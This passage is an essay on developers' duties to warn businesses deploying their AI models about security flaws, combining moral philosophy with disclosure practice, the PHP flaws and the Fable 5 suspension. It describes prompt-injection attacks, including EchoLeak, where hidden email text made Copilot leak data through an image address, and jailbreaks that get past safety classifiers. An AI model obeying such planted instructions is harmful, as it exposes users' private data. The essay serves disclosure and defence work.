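T. M. Scanlon's *Promises and Practices* (1990) includes a principle of loss prevention that applies even to people who never promised anything. If you have deliberately or carelessly led someone to expect that you will do something, and you have good reason to think they will lose a lot by counting on it if you don't, you must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, points out that among Scanlon's principles only the one about promises, Principle F, requires people to do what they led others to expect. Under the others, they can give a warning or pay compensation instead.

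A developer that advertises its model to businesses as suitable for handling messages and files leads them to expect that it will keep the model reasonably safe for that work. If it finds that it can't, it isn't obliged to do the impossible, but it should tell them before they suffer a loss. An insincere developer does something worse. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee 2010) quotes another of Scanlon's principles, which forbids getting people to act by leading them to expect a return that one doesn't intend to give. A developer that sold subscriptions by advertising rapid security fixes it had no plan to make would breach that principle on the day of the sale.

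A developer may owe something to the company even though the company dealt only with a reseller. Scanlon gives an example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, and each has lost a hunting weapon to the other's side. He argues that they can bind themselves to throw the weapons back even though they share no institution, not even one of promising. If he is right, a developer's public statements to businesses might create duties without a contract.

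*Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn 2021) raises the most serious objection to this ground. Jacob's father fears that his son will join the army. Instead of promising not to, Jacob explains that he has no wish to because he objects to the war, has bad shins, and is in love. His father stops worrying. Later the romance fails, Jacob's opinion of the war changes, and he enlists. Lewinsohn thinks that Jacob has not broken any obligation to his father, although he deliberately gave him the assurance that Scanlon's Principle F requires. Like Jacob, developers seldom make promises. They mostly describe their testing and explain why they take security seriously.

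Lewinsohn's case seems to show that such talk creates no duty to deliver. But he is arguing against Principle F, and there can still be a duty to warn even if he is right. If the father had been about to put down a large deposit on Jacob's college fees, Jacob should surely have told him first that he had changed his mind.

Reliance also gives the wrong result for bad developers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Scanlon's case of the Profligate Pal, who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If duties come from expectations, he seems to have no duty to keep it. Likewise, a developer notorious for hiding flaws would owe its deployers less than an honest one, because they never expected to hear from it. This is a good reason not to rest the whole case on premise 4, since the notorious developer still made the model and still knows what is wrong with it.

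### The contractual view

Many people in business would say that a developer owes its deployers only what the contract says. Deployers are companies that have lawyers or can hire one. They accepted "as is" terms, the developer told them that its safeguards were imperfect, and presumably the price reflected both. A deployer that wants guaranteed notice can negotiate for it, and go elsewhere if it can't get it.

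The view has philosophical support. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, another post about Goodin's book, describes the main rival to Goodin's view as the idea that people take on their special responsibilities voluntarily, as they do by promising. Scanlon's theory also seems to help the developer. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen 2011) explains that a speaker can avoid the duty to perform by qualifying what he says, for example by adding that he may change his mind. Adding this is so little trouble, compared with the value of being able to count on people, that nobody can reasonably object to having to do it. A developer that writes "as is" into its terms seems to have added the qualification that Scanlon's theory requires.

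But an "as is" clause only limits what the buyer can expect of the model's quality. It gives the buyer no notice that the developer will keep quiet if it learns how a stranger can steal the buyer's customers' records. A developer could say so in its terms, but few companies would happily sign them, which suggests that most assume the developer would tell them. The clinics' patients signed nothing, so the company can give up its own claims but not theirs.

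The contractual view is strongest for expensive commitments such as a guaranteed date for a fix, compensation, or uninterrupted service. Developers could not promise these to everyone at the same price, and a hobbyist may sensibly prefer a cheap service without them. Businesses can bargain for them, and it would be odd to give a business for free what it declined to pay for. But a short message about a known danger takes little effort to send and may prevent a great deal of harm. The contractual view therefore seems right about most of the extras, though developers seem to owe basic notice even when the contract doesn't require it.

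Those who think a developer owes its deployers nothing more can point to the warning it gave at launch. OpenAI, for example, has said publicly that prompt injection will probably never go away. They can argue that a deployer that knows this and still connects its assistant to patient files has been warned.

The company did have some warning. A warning at launch lets a deployer decide what to connect, and a deployer that ignored it shares the blame. But nobody can tell from it when to act. A ranger who sees a crack opening above a group of skiers still has to shout, even if a sign at the bottom of the mountain warns of avalanches. The company could not have unplugged the assistant every night because of the general warning, since a warning that calls for that is just advice not to buy the model.

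There is also the matter of how much risk the deployer accepted. If a new trick works far more often than the developer had led the company to expect, the company never accepted that risk. So a general warning seems to discharge the duty only up to the level of risk that it described, and a warning too vague to describe any level discharges very little. (Courts face a related question about products that turn out to be dangerous after their sale.)

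### Three difficult deployers

Suppose first that the company had trained the model further on old clinic messages, and that this made the leak easier. The developer then contributed less to the hazard. Any safety promises it made were about the original model, and a fix for that model may not work on the altered version. It would be unreasonable to expect the developer to repair somebody else's changes. But the developer still knows about the flaw in the original, and the company, whose model probably inherited it, doesn't. So the developer still owes the company notice, along with whatever it knows about how modified versions behave, but no longer owes it a working fix. That duty returns to some extent if the developer sells the further training as a service, since it then invited the modification and probably runs the result on its own servers.

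A deployer that ignored earlier notices has a weaker claim to help. Suppose the developer twice told the company to stop the assistant opening records on its own, and nobody there acted. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, notes the widespread belief that fair treatment depends on responsibility, for instance that the compensation someone owes should depend on their responsibility for the harm. On that view, the company has lost most of its claim to compensation or special help. But its reason for ignoring the notices also matters. If they arrived among fifty others about trivial flaws, the developer is partly at fault.

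The developer still owes the deployer the next notice, mainly because the patients weren't the ones who ignored the earlier notices, and sending another takes almost no effort. The developer may even have to do more than before. *Remedial Responsibility for Severe Poverty* discusses situations in which one agent fails to help as it should and a second agent acquires the responsibility. By analogy, if the company will not protect the patients, that responsibility passes to the developer, which could block the assistant from opening files. A deployer that keeps ignoring notices can therefore lose control over its own product, but the developer still owes it the same information.

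Suppose the developer suspects the company itself, because someone using the company's account has been testing ways to extract records. A full description of the flaw might help a thief. Scanlon's principles allow special justifications, and Lewinsohn's list of these, taken from Scanlon, includes emergencies and threats. The developer may therefore withhold the technical details and any early warning, and it can probably suspend the account while it investigates.

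But a suspicion may be wrong, or right about one employee and wrong about the company. On the common belief Tadros describes, how much harm we may fairly do to someone to avert a threat depends on how responsible they are for it. A company whose password a criminal has stolen bears little responsibility. Developers also have an incentive to be suspicious, since suspicion would excuse them from awkward disclosures, so they should have evidence that they could show to someone else. Even when its suspicion is strong, a developer still owes the deployer a bare instruction that protects the users without helping an attacker, such as "disconnect the patient records today".

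### When deployers' interests conflict with third parties'

Early notice protects the deployers who receive it, but if it leaks, attackers can use the flaw on people whose deployers have not been told. Withdrawing a model may protect strangers from criminals who would exploit a jailbreak, though it also takes a working tool away from deployers who had no part in the abuse. Withdrawal can harm third parties too. If a medical assistant disappears overnight, some patients will wait longer for an answer about their medication.

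Whatever priority deployers have must come from what the developer led them to rely on, not from its choosing to do business with them and taking their money. Special relationships do seem to matter. Brooks relates Miller's example of a missing child: anyone has a reason to join the search, but her parents have a further one. Miller, however, allows this extra weight only if the relationship is valuable in itself, the duties are integral to it, and outsiders still get what they are due. Being a customer of an AI company hardly meets the first condition, and reliance is a weaker basis for priority than kinship.

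Goodin (1988) takes nearly the opposite position, arguing in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* that special responsibilities are only devices for getting general duties done. He thinks it is a mistake to give strangers only what is left after we have looked after those close to us. States look after their own citizens because dividing the work that way is efficient, but they still have a duty to help refugees, whom no state protects. By the same reasoning, a developer looks after its deployers because it is well placed to, and people outside any deployer's care, such as the future victims of a jailbreak, have as good a claim to its help. But a developer could then abandon its deployers whenever strangers stood to gain slightly more, so a clinic could not rely on the service when making plans.

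Miller's own view, as Brooks reports it, is that a special tie adds weight when two parties are in a similar position, but it is not a "trump card", and someone in greater need comes before a compatriot who merely wants company. Defenders of the contractual view would add that real conflicts are rare, because a developer can reserve the right to suspend its service and then breaks no promise by doing so. That is true, but a right to suspend does not determine when the developer should use it or how much warning it should give.

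Miller's position seems the most defensible for developers. It would permit a withdrawal that protects strangers from grave harm, even if it seriously harms deployers, but not one that only spares strangers a slight risk. It requires the developer to compare harms that nobody can measure well, and the developer will be tempted to count damage to its own reputation as harm to strangers. If the clinics lose their assistant to protect people they have never met, it is hard to see why they should bear the whole loss, so the developer would have reason to do more for them afterwards.

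## What deployers must be told, and when

Even a deployer with a weak claim to a fix or compensation can expect a warning, so it matters what counts as one. A developer could email its customers that it is "aware of a security issue" and call that notice, but the clinic company could not act on that message.

Adequate notice lets someone who knows the deployer's product, but nothing about the flaw, work out whether the product is at risk, what to do today, what to look for in past records, and when more information will come. It has to arrive while those steps can still prevent harm.

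### What a notice contains

Software vendors have a settled format for telling users about a vulnerability. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, calls for an advisory that includes an identifier, the affected products, a description, the impact, the severity, the remedy and a revision history, among other things. CERT/CC's guide to disclosure calls for much the same. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, provides a good recent example. In October 2026 the PHP team published an advisory (*News Archive*, 2026) about two flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server.

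| Item | PHP's advisory | A notice about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | Every installation that serves web requests, with the highest risk in one common setup | The model, version and access route, and the features that must be on, such as reading outsiders' text or opening files |
| What can happen | A stranger with no password can run their own code on the server | What an attacker can make the model do, and how often the attack works |
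| Severity | Critical | A rating for the model alone, plus the facts a deployer needs to rate its own product |
| Interim measures | Settings to change, with the attack routes each one blocks | Permissions to remove, features to turn off, steps that a person should approve |
| Fix | Four new releases, plus minimal fixes for three older versions | The new version or server-side change, and how often the attack still works after it |
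| Next message | No date, since the fix was already out | A date, even if there may be no news by then |

When the PHP team described interim measures, it warned that only an update was a complete solution and explained what each setting would not block. Turning off one upload feature, for example, "blocks the confirmed session paths but not other variants". A developer that tells deployers to switch on a stronger filter should state just as clearly which attacks still get through.

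A deployer also needs to know how far back to look for past attacks. Amazon's decoy servers, which it runs to attract attackers, recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on October 17, four days before the patches came out. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* explains that administrators should therefore check their logs from October 17 onward, not just from the day of the advisory. A model developer can supply a similar starting date from its own logs. If describing the attack would reveal too much, the developer can offer to search the deployer's traffic itself.

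Finally, deployers must be able to tell whether the fix has reached them. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7, who found that many teams struggled most to confirm they were safe, because version numbers proved unreliable. Deployers using a hosted model may have no version number to check. Once the fix is live, the developer could give them a harmless test message that usually worked on the old model, and they could run it a few dozen times.

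### A notice for the clinic company

In the clinic case, the developer's first notice to the company might read like this (the dates and figures are invented):

> **Security notice 14, version 1, Tuesday, 09:00 UTC.** You may share this notice with customers who need it to protect themselves, but please do not publish it. Hidden text in a message or document can make our model send out information from files it can open. All current versions have this flaw, whether you buy from us or from a cloud reseller. Your product is at risk if the model reads text from outsiders and can also open private records. In our tests the attack worked in 3 of 10 attempts. We have found no sign that anyone has used it, but we have searched our logs only back to November 1. Today, please remove the model's access to private records, or have a member of staff approve each request to open one. Our input filter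 helps, but the attack got past it in 1 of 20 attempts. Please also keep your logs from November 1 onwards. We will search your account's traffic for the attack on request. We expect to change the model on our servers by December 12, and some of its answers may change as a result. We will write again on Thursday at 09:00 UTC, whether or not we have news. For urgent questions, you can call our security line at any hour.

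With this information, the company can decide what to do. An attacker who sent one message to each of the 300 clinics could expect about 90 leaks, or about 15 with the filter on. The filter is therefore not enough, and the company has to remove the assistant's access to the records tonight, though the assistant can keep sorting messages. Because the developer has admitted how far back it looked for attacks, the company also knows how little it proves that none are known.

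The company needs the sentence about passing the notice on because it has to tell the clinics something. Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels, to show how widely a message may be shared. Recipients of an "amber" message may share it with clients who need to know, while a "red" message is only for the people who received it. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the protocol is not legally binding and works only because people choose to respect it.

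### Notice also informs attackers

The more useful a notice is to the clinic company, the more useful it's likely to be to a thief. Even a fix can reveal the flaw. Fastly, which carries traffic for many websites, explains in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that attackers routinely compare a patched program with the original and work out within hours what was broken. They can also probe a network-wide filter to see which requests it blocks. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a public code change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" already discloses the flaw.

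Saying very little also causes problems. When news of the PHP flaws leaked, the PHP team had to announce the coming release before it could safely describe the problem. The announcement gave a time and a severity score but no affected versions, so Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised administrators to assume that every installation might be vulnerable. Some organisations took their sites offline, including Australia's national cyber agency, whose site carried its guidance on the flaws. ITPro reported that some experts thought in hindsight that people had overestimated the threat. A similarly vague notice might lead the clinic company to shut down the whole assistant or ignore the message.

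Model developers can advise deployers to keep private records away from any system that reads strangers' messages. This advice gives attackers almost no new information, because it is already widely known that hidden text can manipulate a model. The sensitive information is the particular trick that works three times in ten. An attacker who learns that such a trick exists may use an AI system to search for it, which is a reason to give few hints.

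A developer with thousands of customers should assume that anything it sends to all of them will become public. The wide notice should therefore contain only what is safe to publish, mainly who is at risk and what to do. The developer can give the attack technique to the few people who need it to build defences. If the wide notice omits the technique, there is little reason to hold it back until a fix exists. It should go out as soon as the developer has confirmed the flaw and found a measure that deployers can take, though some laws set their own deadlines. If deployers can do nothing and nobody is exploiting the flaw, waiting harms them much less and may be right.

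### How word of the PHP flaws got out

The PHP case is a good test of staged notice, in which some people hear early so they can protect others. Calif, a security firm, was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme in which security engineers help open-source maintainers find and fix flaws, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. According to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Calif emailed Dusch, an engineer on the PHP Foundation's security team, to ask for an urgent meeting, and already had a minimal exploit running. By Xataka's timeline, Calif notified the PHP team on August 11, and Wiz, a Google-owned security company, reported its own findings on August 24.

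Over the next two months, the patches also went in advance to Linux distributions, which package PHP for their users, and to vendors that support old versions, while ordinary website owners were told nothing.

Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account of how the secrecy ended. At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media, with wrong claims about their severity but no technical detail. At 19:30 the PHP team announced the release and moved it a day earlier, to 14:00 on October 21, which still left the distributions some time to prepare. About half an hour later Calif published a video of the attack by mistake, and copies remained after it was deleted. At 07:41 the next morning Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software and had received the patches early, released images containing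 the fix, more than six hours ahead of everyone else.

A self-employed consultant was one of the first people to leak the news, posting the CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News. He later apologised. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he explains that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. To keep the restriction from being lost like this, the developer needs to put the sharing rule in the first line of its notice to the clinic company, so that anyone who forwards the notice also forwards the rule.

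Chainguard broke the embargo knowingly. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified releasing the fix. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Lorenc had some reason to worry, since Amazon's decoys recorded exploit attempts from about 02:00 that morning, although Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that it was unclear whether they would have worked on real systems. But the PHP team had publicly reserved the right to release early if attacks began, so Lorenc could have taken his evidence to them and let them decide for everyone. He told the group only after releasing the fix.

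### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI drew on the PHP response to propose a process for critical flaws in widely used software, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes in five stages:

1. The maintainers, the finders and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also set advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect others get a head start. A hosting company might test a mitigation, for example.
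3. Those responding to the flaw bring in governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install it.

Who hears early depends on whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs to prepare, and how well it can keep a secret. Under the plan, comparable organisations get the same treatment, and each receives only the details it needs for its work. The maintainers make the final decision and revisit the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers exploit it, or slow repairs raise the risk.

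The plan's main change is that early access would depend on stated reasons, so a small company could ask why a competitor heard first. It would not have stopped the PHP leak, because it would tell more people before publication, as the PHP team did. OpenAI is asking for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks.

The clinic company protects patients, but under the second factor it can wait for notice because it needs only an hour to disconnect the records. That factor makes sense when a patch will arrive on a known date and the early recipients need time to prepare for it. But a model flaw may have no fix for weeks, and the company needs early notice because its patients are exposed until then. A version of the plan for models would need a fourth factor, how much harm an organisation could prevent by acting before the fix.

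OpenAI wrote the plan for software that other people maintain, and its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise covers flaws it finds in third-party products. When the flaw is in a model, the developer is also the maintainer and would choose who hears first about its own failure. It would be reassuring if an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC could see the developer's list and the reasons for it.

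### Doubts about embargoes

Some people who run embargoes have begun to doubt them. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects that allow at most 90 days of secrecy. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that there are now so many reports that handling them all in private leads to accidents that break embargoes before distributors and deployers have had enough warning. Developers also paste secret reports into public AI services for help with the fix. If he made reports public on arrival, the wider community could help, and he suspected that other people were finding the same bugs with the same AI services anyway.

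Stanley's colleagues replied that some business licences include a promise to keep prompts out of training, that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, and that these services are too slow and expensive to make rediscovering a bug trivial. Stanley settled on using embargoes only when necessary. Himanshu Anand, a researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), thinks a 90-day disclosure window protects nobody when ten unrelated researchers find the same bug in six weeks and AI can turn a patch into an exploit in half an hour.

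The PHP case partly supports Anand, since Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found the same problem independently within weeks. Even so, only one attempt to exploit it is publicly known from the ten weeks before the leak. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large part of the web, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Secrecy seems to have protected many people for a while, though some attacks may have gone undetected.

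Stanley's argument for openness is weaker for hosted models, because volunteers don't have access to the model and so cannot retrain it. His point about volume still applies. An embargo on the attack technique is probably worth keeping, as long as the developer doesn't use it as a reason to withhold the basic warning.

### Flaws the developer fixes on its own servers

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would publish CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do. Before then, it had issued them mainly for flaws that customers had to patch. AI developers could likewise disclose flaws in hosted models they have already repaired, though some may see no point in telling anybody.

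A year later it did so for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's own mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security had found a flaw in it, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions, and put private data into the address of an external image, which the user's software then loaded. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and told customers that they did not need to do anything and that it knew of no customers harmed by attackers.

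Customers still had reasons to want to know. A company may need to check for earlier leaks and examine anything similar it has built on another model. The repair can also change how a product behaves. The French hosting company OVHcloud patched PHP for its shared-hosting customers and told them in *php2shell* that they needed to do "nothing". It then warned that a script that runs out of memory now stops immediately, without the clean-up steps that some developers may rely on.

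One objection is that deployers will get too many notices that require no action. OVHcloud seems right to say at the top that customers need to do nothing, and to put the details below for those who want them. A developer can post such notices on a public page and save email for flaws that need action, or for customers whose data an attacker may have reached. Microsoft's limit to critical flaws also reduces the number of notices, but it lets Microsoft decide which flaws are critical.

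### Who hears about AI flaws now

Most channels for reporting AI flaws do not currently reach deployers. Frontier Model Forum members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats, and dangerous capabilities. The six firms in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for this information, which include improving safeguards and testing models but not warning customers.

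The Forum argues that a narrow agreement keeps the information useful, and that firms share less when they fear legal or competitive consequences. Those are fair reasons not to admit thousands of deployers, but they hardly explain why a member shouldn't pass on a warning. Amazon and Microsoft also resell other developers' models, so either could learn through the Forum of a flaw in a model it sells and have no clear permission to tell the buyers.

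Outside the Forum, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Eight coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure, but recipients don't pass reports on by default, so someone who finds a flaw affecting five developers has to tell all five. The researchers' own tool, FLARE-AI, can send one report to several developers, coordinators and public registries. Deployers that watched the registries would benefit. But the researchers consulted 49 experts in groups, none of which was for businesses that simply use models.

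Developers' written policies are mostly about finders as well. Piao and colleagues sorted the contents of 168 disclosure policies into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, none of which concerns telling customers about vulnerabilities. Commitments about service, such as response times, appear in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of the rest, but these are made to the person reporting the vulnerability. The policies don't show whether companies warn their customers, since a promise to do so would more naturally appear in a contract.

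Non-disclosure terms remove another way for deployers to learn of a vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's bars participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. The developers can still warn anyone they like. But in ordinary software, a vendor has good reason to reach its customers first because it knows that the finder will eventually publish, and a permanent ban on publication removes that reason. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has no non-disclosure agreement. It lets finders tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing.

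Even the reformers would tell deployers late. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would notify affected developers and governments under an embargo, and would tell users of the models once it was safe. That order is sensible for weapons-related jailbreaks, but it should be reversed for a flaw like the clinics', which harms the deployer's own users.

### Whether notices work

Adequate notice is only worth demanding if people act on it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Heartbleed, a flaw made public in April 2014, let outsiders read the memory of servers that used a common piece of encryption software. About three weeks later, Durumeric, Kasten, Adrian and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable. They split the operators into two groups and emailed one group over a week before the other. Before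 the second group was emailed, about 40% of the first group took steps to patch, against about 27% of the second. So roughly one operator in eight took steps to patch because of the email, which is a lot for something that takes almost no effort to send.

Li, Durumeric, Czyz and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested which kinds of notice work best. They wrote to thousands of organisations about exposed industrial equipment, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic, and compared the results with groups they had not contacted. Writing directly to the network's listed contact, with the details in the message, worked better than going through national response teams. But most recipients did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and reminders didn't help.

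Both experiments used emails from strangers. A model developer's emails should work better because they go to paying customers whose addresses it has, except when those customers bought through a reseller. The developer should ask each business account for a security contact and require resellers to forward its notices. It should also put the instructions in the email itself, since each extra link or login probably loses readers.

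Research on drug warnings can help developers decide what to ask of deployers. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi, Dorsey and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of what happened after the US drug regulator issued warnings. When the regulator advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors tended to prescribe the drug less, and monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced use in other groups too. Deployers may respond differently from doctors, but if a developer asks them to "monitor for unusual behaviour", it seems likely that some will stop using the model and many will change nothing. An instruction such as "Remove access to records today" is easier to follow and to check.

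The PHP flaws got more publicity than any developer's email could, yet four weeks after the alert more than half of some 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). That count comes from the scanning firm Censys, and Akamai cites estimates of only two to five million exposed hosts, so the figure is shaky. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) also reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. Many of their owners could not easily have installed the fix, even with a perfect notice.

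The developer of a hosted model applies the fix itself, but deployers must carry out the interim measures, and their users' safety depends on those measures until the fix arrives. A developer that has told deployers to disconnect private records should therefore expect many of them to leave the records connected. It can check this at least roughly, because requests from their products pass through its servers.

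## Restricting and restoring access

When deployers ignore a developer's warning, the developer can limit, downgrade or suspend their access to a hosted model. This protects a clinic's patients, for example, even if the company that deployed the model there never opened the warning email. But it also restricts deployers who did nothing wrong, many of whom were never at risk.

### From a blocked request to full withdrawal

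O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early framework for such measures. They had catastrophes in mind, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, and dealt only with hosted models. They sorted the options into five kinds: barring particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. Deployers care more about how much they lose, which gives roughly this order:

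| Restriction | What changes for the deployer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a type of request | The model refuses some requests and answers the rest | A filter that stops requests for malware |
| Sending requests to a weaker model | The answer comes from a less capable model | Fable 5 passing hacking questions to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Limiting use | Fewer prompts an hour, shorter inputs, or no access to files and tools | A temporary cap on prompts |
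| Verifying identity | Only users who prove who they are keep the sensitive functions | A programme for vetted security professionals |
| Suspending some customers | Those customers lose the model, and the others notice nothing | Cutting off one telecommunications company |
| Full withdrawal | Everyone loses the model | Fable 5 in June 2026 |

The order is only rough, because a "mild" block on biology questions may stop a drug design company from doing nearly everything it wanted the model for.

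Milder restrictions have become routine since 2023. One is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests or outputs while the main model runs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), under 5% of sessions had a request flagged and sent to Opus 4.8, and users were told when this happened.

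Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that deployers who build on the API have to set up the switch to a weaker model themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the HTTP status code for success along with a stop reason, so a program that only checks for error codes could miss the refusal. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If the clinics' assistant ran on Fable 5, a patient's message about a suspected poisoning might trigger a block even though the clinic had done nothing to cause it.

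O'Brien and colleagues warned that a shutdown could break customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths. They recommended keeping a list of approved users who would retain access during a shutdown. They expected the developer to decide on a shutdown and then inform the government, but in June 2026 the government made the decision.

### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had classifiers and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was for vetted defenders in Project Glasswing.

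Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning.

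On June 12 officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces its central demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

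Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic therefore cut off all users' access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., a little over three days after the model went on sale.

Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed barred until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. It returned on July 1 after 18 full days offline.

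In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier has a success rate of over 99% but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that only just gets past them reaches this "safety margin" and not the dangerous abilities beyond it. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got no further than the margin, and the new classifier blocks more requests to close that gap.

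### Three accounts of severity and speed

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's account on X. He wrote, as quoted in the Miami Herald, that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model. "Dario refused," he wrote. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and that officials would never have acted if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

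Anthropic thought there was little to fix. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws in it. According to Anthropic, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On June 30, Anthropic added that every model it had tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5.

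On June 26, CNAS called the jailbreak's severity contested and did not take a side. It was closer to the government's position on how quickly Anthropic acted, writing that Commerce issued its order when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". It blamed the lack of a standing government process for assessing jailbreaks.

The evidence on severity favours Anthropic. Its central claim is easy to check, since anyone who has Amazon's report can run the same prompts on Haiku 4.5, and the government has not published a rebuttal. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. There is still some reason for doubt, because Anthropic's first statement did not mention that the model had written exploit code in one case. Lutnick also referred to the risks "now presented"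 by the models in the post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, which suggests that the government thought the new classifier had made a difference.

The two sides disagree less about speed than they seem to. Anthropic had known of the report for perhaps a day when the government called, and it declined to pull the model because it considered the finding trivial. It might have done better to send a wider range of security-related coding requests to Opus 4.8 that night while it studied the report. Customers would have had more requests blocked unnecessarily but might have kept the model. This is hindsight, though, and the change might not have worked. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

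### What deployers got

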